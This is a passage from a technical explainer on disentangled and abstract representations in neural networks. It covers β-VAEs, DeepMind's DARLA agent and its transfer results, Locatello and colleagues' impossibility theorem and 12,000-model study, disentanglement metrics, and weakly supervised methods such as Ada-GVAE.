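# Disentangled and abstract representations as world models, and whether they help agents generalise

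## What disentangled and abstract representations are

A disentangled representation is an internal code in which a separate part represents each underlying factor of a scene, such as an object's colour or position. In an abstract representation, each factor varies along a straight direction that stays the same whatever values the other factors take. Neural networks can learn both kinds of code, and neuroscientists have found similar ones in recordings from animal brains. Researchers are interested in them mostly because they hope that an agent that has separated the factors of its surroundings will generalise to combinations of them that it has never encountered.

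Each image in a set might show one shape on a plain background. The shape can be any colour from red to blue and can be anywhere from the left edge to the right. Colour and position are the factors of variation, properties of the world that can change while others stay fixed. The deep-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio suggested in *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) that one way to recognise a factor is to ask whether someone could change it without changing the rest.

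An encoder is a network that turns an image, with its thousands of pixel values, into a short list of numbers called a representation. Each number is a latent. A decoder is a network that turns the representation back into an image. A linear readout is a weighted sum of the latents that predicts a factor. Adding a threshold lets it predict a category instead, such as "blue".

### Four codes for the same images

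Suppose the encoder produces just two latents. Here is what four different encoders might give for the four extreme images.

| Code | Red, left | Blue, left | Red, right | Blue, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axis-aligned | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Rotated | (0, 0) | (0.7, 0.7) | (−0.7, 0.7) | (0, 1.4) |
| Curved | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Mixed | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (−1, −1) |

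In the axis-aligned code, the first latent represents colour and the second represents position. The code is abstract, and it is also disentangled in the strict sense that each factor has its own latent or group of latents.

The rotated code is the same square turned by 45 degrees. Both latents change when either factor changes, so neither tracks only colour. But changing colour still moves the code along one diagonal, and changing position moves it along the other, at right angles. The sum of the two latents gives colour and their difference gives position, up to a constant scale. The rotated code is therefore abstract, and it is also disentangled in the broader sense. In that sense, a factor's own part can be any axis or subspace (a line or plane within the space of latents) that changes in other factors don't affect.

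In the curved code, colour sets an angle and position sets the distance from the origin. Moving a shape to the right raises the first latent if the shape is red and the second if it is blue. The code is not abstract, because the direction for position depends on colour, and it is not disentangled, because neither factor has its own fixed line or plane. A curved code can still be disentangled without being abstract. With a third latent, an encoder could wrap the colours around a circle in the first two latents and keep position in the third. Each factor would then have its own subspace, but no weighted sum of the latents would give the angle on the circle.

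The mixed code is neither disentangled nor abstract, because changing the shape from red to blue raises the first latent when the shape is on the left and lowers it when the shape is on the right. The code still loses no information, since all four points differ and a decoder could redraw every image from them.

Published definitions of these terms differ slightly. Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations Through Multi-Task Learning*, call a representation abstract when it encodes each factor linearly and the directions are roughly perpendicular, and disentangled when the factors are perpendicular, linear or not. Perpendicular directions keep a change in one factor from interfering with the readout of another. For example, if the position and colour directions overlap, moving a red shape to the right might also shift its representation halfway towards blue. A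 colour readout trained only on shapes on the left would then place that red shape exactly on the boundary between red and blue.

Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, treat neuroscience's "abstract" and machine learning's "disentangled" as names for the same geometry. But machine-learning researchers have often meant the stricter, axis-aligned version, in which each factor has its own neuron, and several of their numerical scores for disentanglement assume it. Vafidis and colleagues argue that this alignment is unimportant if a linear readout can isolate each factor anyway. Brain recordings give some support to their view. The review *Symmetry-Based Representations for Artificial and Biological General Intelligence*, which defines factors by the transformations that change one and leave the others unchanged,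 describes primate codes for task variables that are rotated but otherwise have the expected geometry. Neuroscientists do sometimes test the strict version. *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons* matched individual neurons against individual latents, because the usual comparisons cannot distinguish a rotated code from an aligned one.

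"Abstraction" has a third meaning that is easy to confuse with these. *Abstraction for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Shanahan and Mitchell, 2022) uses the word for the ability to see an analogy, form a concept from it and apply the concept elsewhere, as when a child who has fetched a ball with a stick works out how to knock a prize off a pillar. This ability goes far beyond representing colour as a straight direction.

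### Why such a code should help with new combinations

A rule for telling blue from red can be learned from just the two images with the shape on the left. In the axis-aligned code, the rule is "blue if the first latent exceeds 0.5", and it also works when the shape is on the right. The equivalent rule works in the rotated code too. In the mixed code, the same rule labels the blue shape on the right as red, because its first latent is −1. In the curved code, a red-or-blue rule learned on the left also works on the right, but a left-or-right rule learned on red shapes ("right if the first latent exceeds 1.5") labels every blue shape as left.

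Johnston and Fusi test for abstraction by training a linear classifier on one half of the range of factor values and testing it on the other half. They illustrate this with berries that vary in colour and shape. In a stricter version, the readout has to predict the factor's numerical value, which exposes small distortions that a yes-or-no category would hide.

The reason it works is arithmetic. In an abstract code each change of factor adds the same step wherever it happens, so three of the images fix the fourth:

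code(blue, right) = code(blue, left) + code(red, right) − code(red, left)

The axis-aligned and rotated rows of the table satisfy this equation, but the curved and mixed rows do not. More generally, *n* factors with *m* values each have *m*ⁿ combinations. When the equation holds, the codes of one reference image and, for each factor, *m* − 1 images that change only that factor determine the codes for all of them. That is 1 + *n*(*m* − 1) images, so with six factors of ten values each, 55 images are enough for a million combinations. If a readout is a weighted sum of the code's entries, its outputs for those 55 images also determine its outputs for the rest.

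This argument depends on three unstated conditions. One is that the encoder maps the new image, a blue shape on the right, to the position given by the equation. An encoder that has only processed the other three images may well map it somewhere else.

The benefit of a disentangled code also depends on the task treating the factors separately. Suppose the task is to pick out shapes that are either blue on the left or red on the right. In the axis-aligned code, these occupy opposite corners of a square, and no linear readout can separate them from the other two. In the mixed code, the sum of the latents separates them, because it is 1 for both target shapes and 0 and −2 for the others. Johnston and Fusi acknowledge that codes that mix factors in many dimensions make it easy to learn arbitrary new behaviours, but that what is learned often fails to carry over to other contexts. Choosing a disentangled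 code therefore makes sense if most future tasks will depend on one or a few factors at a time.

The last condition is that each factor value has appeared in training. Data that differ from the training data in some stated respect are called out-of-distribution, and they can pose two different challenges. One is an unseen combination, which is a new pairing of familiar values, such as a blue shape on the right after training on blue shapes elsewhere and shapes of other colours on the right. The other is extrapolation to a value that never occurred in training, such as green after training only on shades from red to blue. The arithmetic above works only for unseen combinations, because there is no step to add for green. An encoder might happen to continue the pattern sensibly, but training doesn't force it to. When a system handles either challenge with no further training, researchers call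 this zero-shot transfer.

Separating factors is also different from discarding them. An encoder that ignored position would encode an object's colour the same way wherever the object was, and engineers often want this invariance. But Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) argued in *Representation Learning* that it is hard to know in advance which factors later tasks will need. They recommended separating as many factors as possible and discarding as little information as is practical.

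### From factorial codes to disentangling

The combinatorial argument is older than deep learning. In *Redundancy reduction revisited* (2001), the physiologist Horace Barlow traces the argument's background to the 1950s, when he and the psychologist Fred Attneave applied Claude Shannon's new information theory to the senses. Parts of a sensory message can be predicted from other parts, and both men thought the brain must exploit this redundancy.

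*Finding Minimum Entropy Codes* (Barlow, Kaushal and Mitchison, 1989) made the proposal more precise. To learn whether an event predicts food, an animal has to know how often the event happens anyway. If the elements of its code are statistically independent, it can work this out for any combination of them by multiplying their probabilities. For example, when one shape in ten is blue and half of all shapes are on the right, one in twenty should be both, and the animal can work this out without having counted blue shapes on the right. A code that has independent elements and loses no information is called a factorial code. Barlow and his co-authors looked for approximations to one by recoding pairs and triples of bits in a 7-bit code for keyboard characters. A few years later, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a method for neural networks in *Learning Factorial Codes by Predictability Minimization*.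 For each unit in the code, a predictor is trained to predict the unit's value from the other units, while the unit is trained to be as hard to predict as possible.

Barlow later thought the original programme was wrong to emphasise compression but right about the importance of finding the statistical structure in sensory input. The primary visual cortex has about a billion neurons to process the output of some two million optic-nerve fibres. Compact codes in which many neurons fire at once are also bad for estimating how often a particular input occurs.

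Disentanglement is closely related to statistical independence, but the two can differ. A factorial code has independent latents, so it depends on how often values occur together in the data. Disentanglement instead depends on which properties can vary separately in the world. For example, if most of the blue shapes in a dataset are on the right, colour and position are correlated, so a code with one latent for each cannot have independent latents.

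Bengio and colleagues made disentangling a central aim of deep learning. They assumed that several factors generate the data, and that what a system learns about one factor mostly holds across many settings of the others. They also argued for codes with many reusable elements, because *N* on-or-off units can distinguish up to 2 to the power *N* regions of the input, while a clustering method needs separate parameters for each region. This second argument supports spreading information over many units, which a thoroughly mixed code can do as well as a disentangled one.

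They acknowledged that nobody knew how to turn the aim into a training objective. They suggested building in general assumptions, for instance that most factors change slowly over time, or that only a few matter for any one input. Such assumptions give a model or training method an inductive bias, a built-in tendency that favours some solutions over others. The factors are identifiable if they can be recovered from the available data up to harmless changes such as reordering or rescaling the latents.

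Early evidence of disentangling was thin. Bengio's 2013 survey, *Deep Learning of Representations*, cites networks trained on Amazon reviews in which some units responded mainly to the type of product and others mainly to whether the review was favourable, but the separation was never clean. It also describes an artificial image task that none of the black-box methods its designers tried could learn. A network could learn the task from fully disentangled inputs, but unsupervised training on the raw images did not produce enough disentangling to help.

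### Two senses of "world model"

Barlow (1989), in *Unsupervised Learning*, connected codes with independent elements to two older ideas from psychology, Edward Tolman's cognitive maps and Kenneth Craik's "working models". Craik proposed in 1943 that organisms carry small models of reality in their heads and try out actions on them. The phrase "world model" now has two senses, one corresponding to each idea.

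"World model" can mean a map, which is an internal account of the present state (there is a blue shape and it is on the right). It can also mean a predictor, which covers both the present state and how it changes when the agent acts (if the agent pushes the shape left, it will be in the middle and still blue). A predictor takes the state *s* and action *a* at time *t* and gives the probabilities of the next state, *p*(*s*ₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ). *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines the term loosely enough to include both meanings, and *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) says that inconsistent use of the term has made methods hard to compare.

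According to the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), a video generator may produce convincing futures while losing track of the hidden state that matters for control, and a model that represents the current state very well may generate poor images. The team concludes that the strongest systems will need both to track state and to generate convincing futures.

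Disentanglement by itself concerns only how the world is represented. When Vafidis and colleagues write that disentangled representations serve as world models, they mean that the code isolates the factors of the world, and they don't claim that it can predict what an action will do. It might still make prediction easier. In the axis-aligned code, a push to the left changes one latent and leaves the other unchanged, so a predictor has less to learn. Bengio likewise expected that new information would require changes only to the parts of a model that it concerns.

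To control something, an agent needs more than a representation of the current image. A single image shows where a shape is but not how fast it is moving, so the agent usually needs some memory of earlier observations. It also needs a goal. In reinforcement learning, the goal is set by a reward, a numerical score that the agent receives after acting and learns to increase by trial and error. Finally, it needs a policy, the rule by which it chooses actions from its representation. *K-PWM* (2026) summarises an influential design by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber that has three separate components. One compresses images, a recurrent network predicts what comes next, and a controller picks the actions. Some agents have no predictor and train a policy directly on the compressed images.

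Even a perfect encoder does not guarantee that the policy will use its output well. Suppose an encoder has seen every colour and produces the axis-aligned code, but the policy trains only on red shapes. The colour latent is then always 0, so the policy network's weight on it has no effect, and training leaves that weight at its random starting value. When the agent first sees a blue shape, the latent becomes 1 and the arbitrary weight starts to affect the agent's actions.

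## DARLA, an agent that acts on a disentangled image code

An agent that learns its image code and its policy together, from reward alone, can learn shortcuts that fail in new settings. Suppose it gains reward for collecting oranges, which are always in blue rooms, and loses reward for collecting apples, which are always in red rooms. The agent can learn this task with a single feature for "orange in a blue room", without representing fruit and room separately, but that feature doesn't help when an orange appears in a red room. Higgins, Pal and colleagues (2017) use a version of this example in *DARLA* to argue that the image encoder should be trained first, without reward. They built their DisentAngled Representation Learning Agent this way at DeepMind, and knew of no earlier experiment that had tested whether disentangled codes help in reinforcement learning.

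### The variational autoencoder and the role of β

DARLA's encoder is part of a variational autoencoder, a design from Kingma and Welling's *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013). An ordinary autoencoder trains an encoder and a decoder together to reproduce each image from its code. In the variational version, the encoder gives each latent a mean μ and a standard deviation σ instead of a single number. The decoder receives a random draw, *z* = μ + σε, where ε is fresh noise from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Averaged over the images, training maximises

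E[log *p*(*x*|*z*)] − KL(*q*(*z*|*x*) ‖ *p*(*z*))

The first term is the log-probability that the decoder gives to the original image *x* when it has only the noisy code *z*, so this term favours accurate reconstruction. The second term is a cost. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution for this image, *q*(*z*|*x*), is from a fixed distribution *p*(*z*) called the prior. The prior is usually an independent standard bell curve for each latent, and the cost of one latent is then

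½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

This penalty is zero when μ is 0 and σ is 1, but a latent like that is pure noise and tells the decoder nothing about the image. For the latent to carry information, μ has to vary from image to image or σ has to shrink, and either change increases the penalty. With μ at 1, the penalty rises from about 0.8 nats at a σ of 0.5 to about 2.3 nats at a σ of 0.1 (a nat is roughly 1.44 bits), so the objective penalises more precise latents more heavily.

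Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, multiplied that price by an adjustable number:

E[log *p*(*x*|*z*)] − β KL(*q*(*z*|*x*) ‖ *p*(*z*))

Setting β to 1 gives the original variational autoencoder. The formula comes from seeking the best reconstruction subject to a cap on the divergence, with β expressing how tightly the cap binds. The best value of β depends on the data and the network. In the experiments, β was 5 for images of chairs, 20 for computer-generated faces and 250 for photographs of celebrities.

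It is not obvious why a higher price should separate factors. Part of the answer comes from Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, who used the fact that the average divergence over a dataset splits exactly into two parts:

average KL = I(*x*; *z*) + KL(*q*(*z*) ‖ *p*(*z*))

I(*x*; *z*) measures how much information the code carries about the image. The other part compares the distribution of codes across the whole dataset, *q*(*z*), with the prior, in which the latents are independent. Raising β pushes the latents towards independence, much as in Barlow's factorial codes, but it also makes the encoder discard information about the image. Kim and Mnih thought this loss might be unnecessary. Their method adds a penalty only for dependence between latents, and it disentangled better than a β-VAE at the same reconstruction quality.

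Independence doesn't determine which axes the code uses, though. A round, bell-shaped cloud of codes looks the same after any rotation, so the rotated code from the previous section could match the prior just as well as the axis-aligned one. (A later theorem shows that unlabelled data alone cannot single out the factors.) Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, suggest that the form of the encoder's noise favours the axis-aligned code. Drawing a shape a few pixels out of place harms the reconstruction much more than drawing it slightly the wrong size. The noise that gives the lowest loss is therefore narrow in the direction that encodes position and wide in the direction that encodes size. But the encoder sets a separate σ for each latent and can't correlate the noise between latents, so it can produce noise of that shape only if position and size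 are on different latents.

Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, analyse a similar effect theoretically. Uncorrelated noise pushes the decoder to turn small changes in different latents into perpendicular changes in the image. This resembles principal component analysis, a standard method that finds perpendicular directions of greatest variation. The effect is an "accident" because the uncorrelated noise was chosen for mathematical convenience, not for disentangling. These arguments are about what matters for reconstruction, which need not match the factors a person would name. Kalinin (2026), in *The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces and its consequences for representation*, warns that groups of images can line up with the latent axes even when the axes don't correspond to separate physical factors.

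The penalty on precision also explains which details disappear. Burgess and colleagues gave a decoder noisy copies of the true factors of simple white shapes on a black background, and gradually raised the total information allowed from 0.5 to 25 nats. Below 5 nats, the copies carried only horizontal and vertical position. They began to carry size at about 6 nats, followed by shape and finally rotation. Because Burgess and colleagues supplied the factors, the experiment shows the order in which a limited code keeps them, but not whether a β-VAE can find them. The order depends on how many pixels each factor affects, so a limited code drops a property that affects few pixels early, even if a later task depends on it.

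### Hats and cans in the pink room

This happened to DARLA in DeepMind Lab, a three-dimensional game environment with a first-person view. The rooms had pink or green walls and contained hats, cans, cakes and balloons. The team collected images for the encoder using an unrewarded agent that moved around avoiding walls, because close-ups of walls otherwise dominated the data. Every kind of object appeared in both rooms, so the images did not link any object to a wall colour.

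The β-VAE's reconstructions left out the objects when β was high enough to separate the factors. A hat covers so few pixels that omitting it adds less to the loss than encoding it does. The code therefore lacks the information an agent needs to tell hats from cans.

The team repaired this with a second network, a denoising autoencoder. Its input is an image with a random rectangle blanked out, and its training target is the complete image. The hope is that filling in the gap requires features that reflect what is in the scene. The team froze this network and passed both the original image *x* and the β-VAE's reconstruction *x̂* through it. They then replaced the β-VAE's pixel-by-pixel reconstruction term with the difference between the two sets of features, *J*(*x̂*) and *J*(*x*):

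−E‖*J*(*x̂*) − *J*(*x*)‖² − β KL(*q*(*z*|*x*) ‖ *p*(*z*))

The new model kept the objects. Its reconstruction term has different units, so its β is on a different scale, and the disentangled version used a β of 1. To choose β, the team varied one latent at a time, decoded the results and checked whether each latent changed a single recognisable property. Although training used no labels, choosing the model therefore relied on people who knew which factors to look for.

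With the encoder frozen, the agent then learned a policy from reward. Each can or balloon was worth +1 and each hat or cake −1, and episodes lasted up to 60 seconds. During training, cakes and balloons appeared in both rooms, but hats and cans appeared only in the green one. The team tested the agent in a pink room with hats and cans, without further training.

The cakes and balloons are important because they encouraged DARLA's policy to ignore the walls. Unlike the policy in the previous section, which trained only on red shapes, DARLA's policy trained in both rooms, and balloons were worth the same in each. The test was whether it would also ignore the walls with hats and cans. The policy had never seen those objects in a pink room, but the encoder's training images had included them there, so the test was easier for the encoder.

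### From a simulated arm to a real one

The second task used Jaco, a robotic arm that had to bring its hand close to an object, guided by a colour camera. The encoder trained on four million simulated frames in which the arm reached for invisible targets, so that the positions of the arm and the visible object varied independently. An ordinary β-VAE with pixel error and a β of 175 was adequate here. The policy then trained in simulation under varying camera positions, table colours and object colours.

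One test was in simulation, with object colours that had never occurred in training and camera positions that barely overlapped with the training ones. Higgins and colleagues call this extrapolation, though for colour it was mild, because the withheld colours were ten small regions inside a range that training otherwise covered. The other test used the real arm, with colours and camera positions from the same ranges as in training, but the real scene had shadows, shiny surfaces and multiple light sources that the simulator left out.

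The team compared DARLA with agents that used two other frozen encoders trained on the same images. One was an entangled β-VAE, identical to DARLA's except for a lower β (0.1 in the game and 1 for the arm). The other was a plain denoising autoencoder with no noise in its latents. They also tested standard agents without the pretrained encoder, and a version of DARLA whose encoder kept changing while the policy learned.

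In the game they repeated the comparison with three learning algorithms. DQN estimates the long-run reward of each action. A3C trains a policy and an estimate of future reward from many copies of the game running in parallel. Episodic control looks up which actions paid off in the most similar situations it has stored. The arm experiments used only A3C. These are the average rewards per episode in the changed settings:

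| Agent | Game, DQN | Game, A3C | Game, episodic control | Arm, new simulation | Real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard agent | 1.86 | 5.32 | −0.41 | 97.64 | 94.56 |
| Denoising autoencoder | 7.83 | 6.74 | 5.59 | 85.15 | 100.72 |
| Entangled β-VAE | 3.45 | 15.66 | 5.69 | 84.77 | 59.99 |
| DARLA | 10.25 | 19.70 | 11.41 | 100.85 | 108.20 |
| DARLA, encoder fine-tuned | 13.36 | 1.40 | not tested | 86.59 | 99.25 |

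DARLA scored higher than the standard agent and both of the other frozen encoders in every column. The scores vary a lot (19.70 ± 5.43 for DARLA with A3C, compared with 15.66 ± 5.19 for the entangled code), but Higgins and colleagues report that DARLA's differences from the baselines are statistically significant at the 1% level.

The paper gives the median improvement over the standard agents as 270.3% in one place and 2.7 times in another. The 270.3% is the gain with A3C in the game, where the table shows the score rising from 5.32 to 19.70, which is 3.7 times the standard agent's score. The other gains were 451% with DQN, 14% on the real arm and 3% in the new simulation. Episodic control has no meaningful percentage because the standard agent scored below zero. The median is 270.3% if episodic control is counted as one of the large gains, and 142% if it is left out. Both medians obscure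 how much smaller the gains were on the arm.

### Separation or compression?

Comparing DARLA with the standard agents is also a weak test of disentangling, because the standard agents had no pretraining. In the game, the entangled encoder achieved 72% of DARLA's gain over the standard agent with A3C, but only 19% with DQN. In some cases, pretraining an encoder and freezing it evidently provides much of the benefit, even if the code is entangled.

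The comparison with the entangled β-VAE is fairer, but β changes both how well the latents separate the factors and how much information they carry. On the arm task, DARLA's encoder used 8 of its 32 latents to carry information about the image, while the entangled one used all 32. In the game, DARLA's encoder used 20. Higgins and colleagues found it surprising that the code with less information did better. Carrying less information may be part of the reason, because a policy can't come to depend on an incidental detail that the code leaves out. Scrambling DARLA's latents with a fixed, reversible function before passing them to the policy could test this, since it would keep the information but destroy the separation. None of the comparisons did this.

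Neither explanation fully accounts for the denoising autoencoder's results, so something else about the encoders must also affect transfer. The autoencoder also used all 32 latents, and its training did not encourage separate factors, yet on the real arm it scored 68% more than the entangled β-VAE and came within 7% of DARLA.

The scores in the table also don't separate transfer from general competence. DARLA learned the original game faster than the agents with the other two frozen encoders and reached a higher final score, so some of its lead probably existed before the game changed.

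Higgins and colleagues also trained encoders with a range of β values. To measure how disentangled each one was, they trained linear classifiers to name the room and the object from the code, using only some of the room–object pairs, and tested them on the rest. Like Johnston and Fusi's test, this test measures whether a code is abstract, not whether it is axis-aligned. The results correlated with the game scores of agents using episodic control (*r* = 0.6, or 36% of the variation in scores), although a much larger robot study later found otherwise. Changing β also changed how much information the encoders kept.

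The results of fine-tuning the encoder during policy training are even harder to interpret. With A3C, fine-tuning cut the score in the pink room from 19.70 to 1.40, which fits the original worry that training on reward makes a code specific to its training rooms. With DQN, it raised the score from 10.25 to 13.36, the best DQN result in the table. The encoder may have kept its factors separate under DQN, or the policy may not have needed separate factors. Higgins and colleagues left the question for future work.

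## Twelve thousand models and a proof that data alone cannot single out the factors

DARLA's designers had to know the factors to choose its encoder. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, asked whether a method could work without that knowledge. They proved that unlabelled images alone cannot determine which factors produced them, then trained more than 12,000 models to find out how much this limitation matters in practice.

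### Two sets of factors for the same images

Suppose colour *c* and position *p* vary independently. Each follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1, and a generator *g* turns them into the image *g*(*c*, *p*). Rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives two new quantities:

*u* = (*c* − *p*)/√2 and *v* = (*c* + *p*)/√2

*u* and *v* both have mean 0 and variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Their covariance is (var *c* − var *p*)/2 = 0, and for linear mixtures of independent Gaussians, zero covariance means independence. So *u* and *v* are independent Gaussians with the same distribution as *c* and *p*. Another generator could take *u* and *v*, compute *c* = (*u* + *v*)/√2 and *p* = (*v* − *u*)/√2, and pass the results to *g*, producing the same images with the same probabilities.

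Someone who has only the images can't tell which pair produced them, however many images there are. An encoder aligned with one pair's axes is rotated relative to the other's.

A rotated code is still abstract, but other transformations also leave the round Gaussian cloud unchanged. One of them turns each point around the centre by an angle that depends on its distance from the centre. In the resulting code, the direction for colour varies with the point's position in the cloud.

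Factors that are equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1 need an extra trick, because they fill a square, and a rotated square no longer fits its old outline. Locatello and colleagues replace each value with the Gaussian value of the same rank. For example, 0.9 exceeds 90% of the uniform values, so it becomes 1.28, which exceeds 90% of the Gaussian ones. They then rotate the Gaussian pair and convert the results back to ranks. With the 45-degree rotation above, four images come out like this:

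| Colour, position | As Gaussians | Rotated | Converted back |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.5) | (1.28, 0) | (0.91, 0.91) | (0.82, 0.82) |
| (0.9, 0.9) | (1.28, 1.28) | (0, 1.81) | (0.50, 0.97) |
| (0.1, 0.5) | (−1.28, 0) | (−0.91, −0.91) | (0.18, 0.18) |
| (0.1, 0.9) | (−1.28, 1.28) | (−1.81, 0) | (0.03, 0.50) |

Over the whole dataset, the latents in the last column are independent and uniform, like the originals. But moving the shape from 0.5 to 0.9 changes them by (−0.32, 0.15) at one colour and by (−0.15, 0.32) at the other, so this code isn't even abstract.

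The theorem covers any set of two or more independent factors *z* that have a probability density. For any such set, infinitely many one-to-one maps *f* give *f*(*z*) the same distribution as *z*, even though every component of *f*(*z*) depends on every factor (∂*f*ᵢ/∂*z*ⱼ ≠ 0 for all *i* and *j*, at almost every point).

Researchers in independent component analysis, which tries to recover independent sources from mixed signals, had known of the problem for twenty years. When the mixing is linear, non-Gaussian sources are identifiable, as Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) explain in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*. But Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that if the mixing can be any nonlinear function, there are always infinitely many solutions. For any two observed variables, they could construct a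 function of both that is independent of the first. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls the consequence absurd, since any observed variable, such as the brightness of one pixel, could then count as an independent source. Locatello and colleagues present their contribution as explicitly constructing alternatives that are completely entangled.

The theorem does not rule out success in practice, because a training method might have an inductive bias towards *c* and *p*. The uncorrelated noise in a β-VAE's encoder may be such a bias. The bias also has to match how the real factors affect the images, and only experiments can show whether it does.

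### How to score a code

Such experiments need a numerical measure of disentanglement, and most measures need the true factor values. The mutual information gap, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2018, measures whether one latent stands out for each factor:

MIG = average over factors of (*I*₁ − *I*₂)/*H*

*H* is the factor's entropy, the number of bits needed to specify its value. *I*₁ is how many of those bits the most informative latent supplies, and *I*₂ is how many the second most informative supplies. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) estimates these quantities from 10,000 images, after sorting each latent's values into 20 bins.

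If the four images of red and blue shapes on the left and right are equally likely, colour has an entropy of one bit. In the axis-aligned code, the first latent carries the whole bit and the second carries none, so the gap is 1. In the rotated code, the first latent is 0.7 for one blue image, −0.7 for one red image and 0 for the other two. It reveals the colour half of the time, so it carries half a bit about colour. The second latent also carries half a bit, so the gap is 0. The gaps for position are the same, so the rotated code gets the lowest possible score even though linear readouts recover both factors from it perfectly.

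DCI, from Eastwood and Williams (2018), stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. To compute it, researchers train a predictor for each factor, often a collection of decision trees, and record how much it relies on each latent. A latent's disentanglement score is 1 minus the entropy of its importance across the factors, and the overall score averages these, with more weight on the important latents. If the first latent has importance 0.9 for colour and 0.1 for position, and the second has the reverse, each has an entropy of 0.47 and the overall score is 0.53. Completeness applies the same calculation to the spread of each factor over latents, and informativeness is the predictors' error.

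MIG and DCI disentanglement can therefore disagree. Suppose two latents are identical copies of colour and a third represents position. DCI disentanglement is 1 because no latent mixes factors, but MIG is only 0.5 because the two colour latents are equally informative about colour.

### Results from the 12,000 models

Locatello and colleagues tested six methods, each a variational autoencoder with an added or adjusted penalty. They ran each method at six penalty strengths on seven image datasets, and trained every combination from 50 random starting points, or seeds. The datasets included cars, toys, solid shapes in a room, and flat shapes on backgrounds cut from Edvard Munch's *The Scream*. Every model had the same network architecture and ten latents.

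No method was consistently best. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores, and method and penalty strength together explained 59%. The random seed accounted for the remaining 41%, and a poor setting with a lucky seed often beat a good setting with an unlucky one.

Strengthening the penalties generally made the noisy latent samples that go to the decoder less correlated. But in most of the methods, it unexpectedly increased the correlation between the encoder's means, which researchers usually use as the representation.

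The variation between runs matters more because reconstruction error and the other quantities available without labels did not reliably identify the good ones. Locatello and colleagues also tried choosing a method and penalty strength on a dataset with labels and reusing them elsewhere. On the same dataset and measure, but with a new seed, the chosen setting matched or beat a randomly selected model 80.7% of the time. This fell to 59.3% on a different dataset, and to 54.9% when the measure also changed, which is only slightly better than chance.

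However, *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (Locatello, 2021) reports that labelling 0.01% to 0.5% of the images, even imprecisely, was enough to train and select disentangled models on seven datasets. For 500,000 images, that is 50 to 2,500 labelled images.

The 2019 study also tested whether disentangled codes allow later learning from fewer labelled examples. The team trained classifiers to predict each factor from the code, then divided their accuracy with 100 labelled examples by their accuracy with 10,000. Models with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have higher ratios. The ratio is an imperfect test, because a code that raised both accuracies by the same proportion would leave it unchanged. Locatello and colleagues also urged caution, since few of their models were well disentangled.

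### Faster learning on visual puzzles

Predicting one factor at a time is also easy, and a harder task gave a different result. *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?* (van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues, 2019) used puzzles modelled on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a common format in IQ tests. Each puzzle was a three-by-three grid of images with the last one missing. One, two or three factors, such as the colour of the floor, stayed constant along each row, and the solver had to pick the missing image from six candidates. The wrong candidates resembled the right one but broke the pattern.

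The team, two of whom had also worked on the 12,000-model study, trained 360 encoders without labels on two datasets. They froze each encoder and trained ten puzzle-solving networks on its codes, 3,600 in all. Each solver trained for 100,000 steps, with 32 new puzzles at each step. The solvers eventually averaged about 80% on one dataset and 90% on the other, against about 17% for guessing.

Up to about 20,000 steps, solvers with more disentangled codes tended to be more accurate. The correlation was strongest for two measures that hold one factor fixed while the others vary and check which latents respond, and relatively weak for MIG. Reconstruction error predicted early accuracy much less well than the best disentanglement measures, which suggests that how the information was arranged mattered, not just how much there was.

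By 100,000 steps, the correlation with disentanglement had mostly disappeared, and reconstruction error had become the better predictor. With enough training, the solvers had learned to use entangled codes.

These results are compatible with the earlier negative one. To solve a puzzle, a network must compare several factors across many images, so a code that separates those factors helps more. But the benefit was faster learning, and even 20,000 steps amount to 640,000 puzzles. The test puzzles also came from the same distribution as the training puzzles, so they did not test generalisation to new settings.

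### Pairs of images that share some factors

The impossibility proof assumes that each image is an independent draw. But an agent watching a scene receives related images, in which most factors stay the same from one moment to the next. This helps tell codes apart, because a change in position alone alters one latent in an axis-aligned code and both latents in a rotated one.

Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) turned this into a theorem in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*. Their data are pairs of images in which the second image keeps a random subset of the first one's factors and draws new values for the other *k*. Nobody labels which factors changed. With unlimited data, any model that reproduces the distribution of pairs and follows the same sharing rule must recover each factor in its own latent, though the latents may be in any order and each may be stretched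 unevenly. Uneven stretching is harmless for new combinations, because a change from red to blue still adds the same step at every position.

The theorem has several conditions:

- The factors are continuous and independent.
- The generator is smooth and reversible, so no two settings of the factors give the same image.
- The number of changed factors, *k*, is fixed and known.
- The shared subsets vary enough to isolate every factor. For each one, two randomly drawn subsets must have some chance of overlapping in that factor alone.

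The practical version, Ada-GVAE, drops the requirement to know *k*. For each pair of images, it works as follows:

1. The encoder produces a mean and a variance for every latent of both images.
2. For each latent, the method computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two resulting distributions.
3. It sets a threshold halfway between the largest and smallest divergences, and treats latents below the threshold as shared.
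4. It gives both images the same mean and variance for each shared latent, by averaging the two originals.
5. The decoder reconstructs both images, and training uses the β-VAE objective on the pair.

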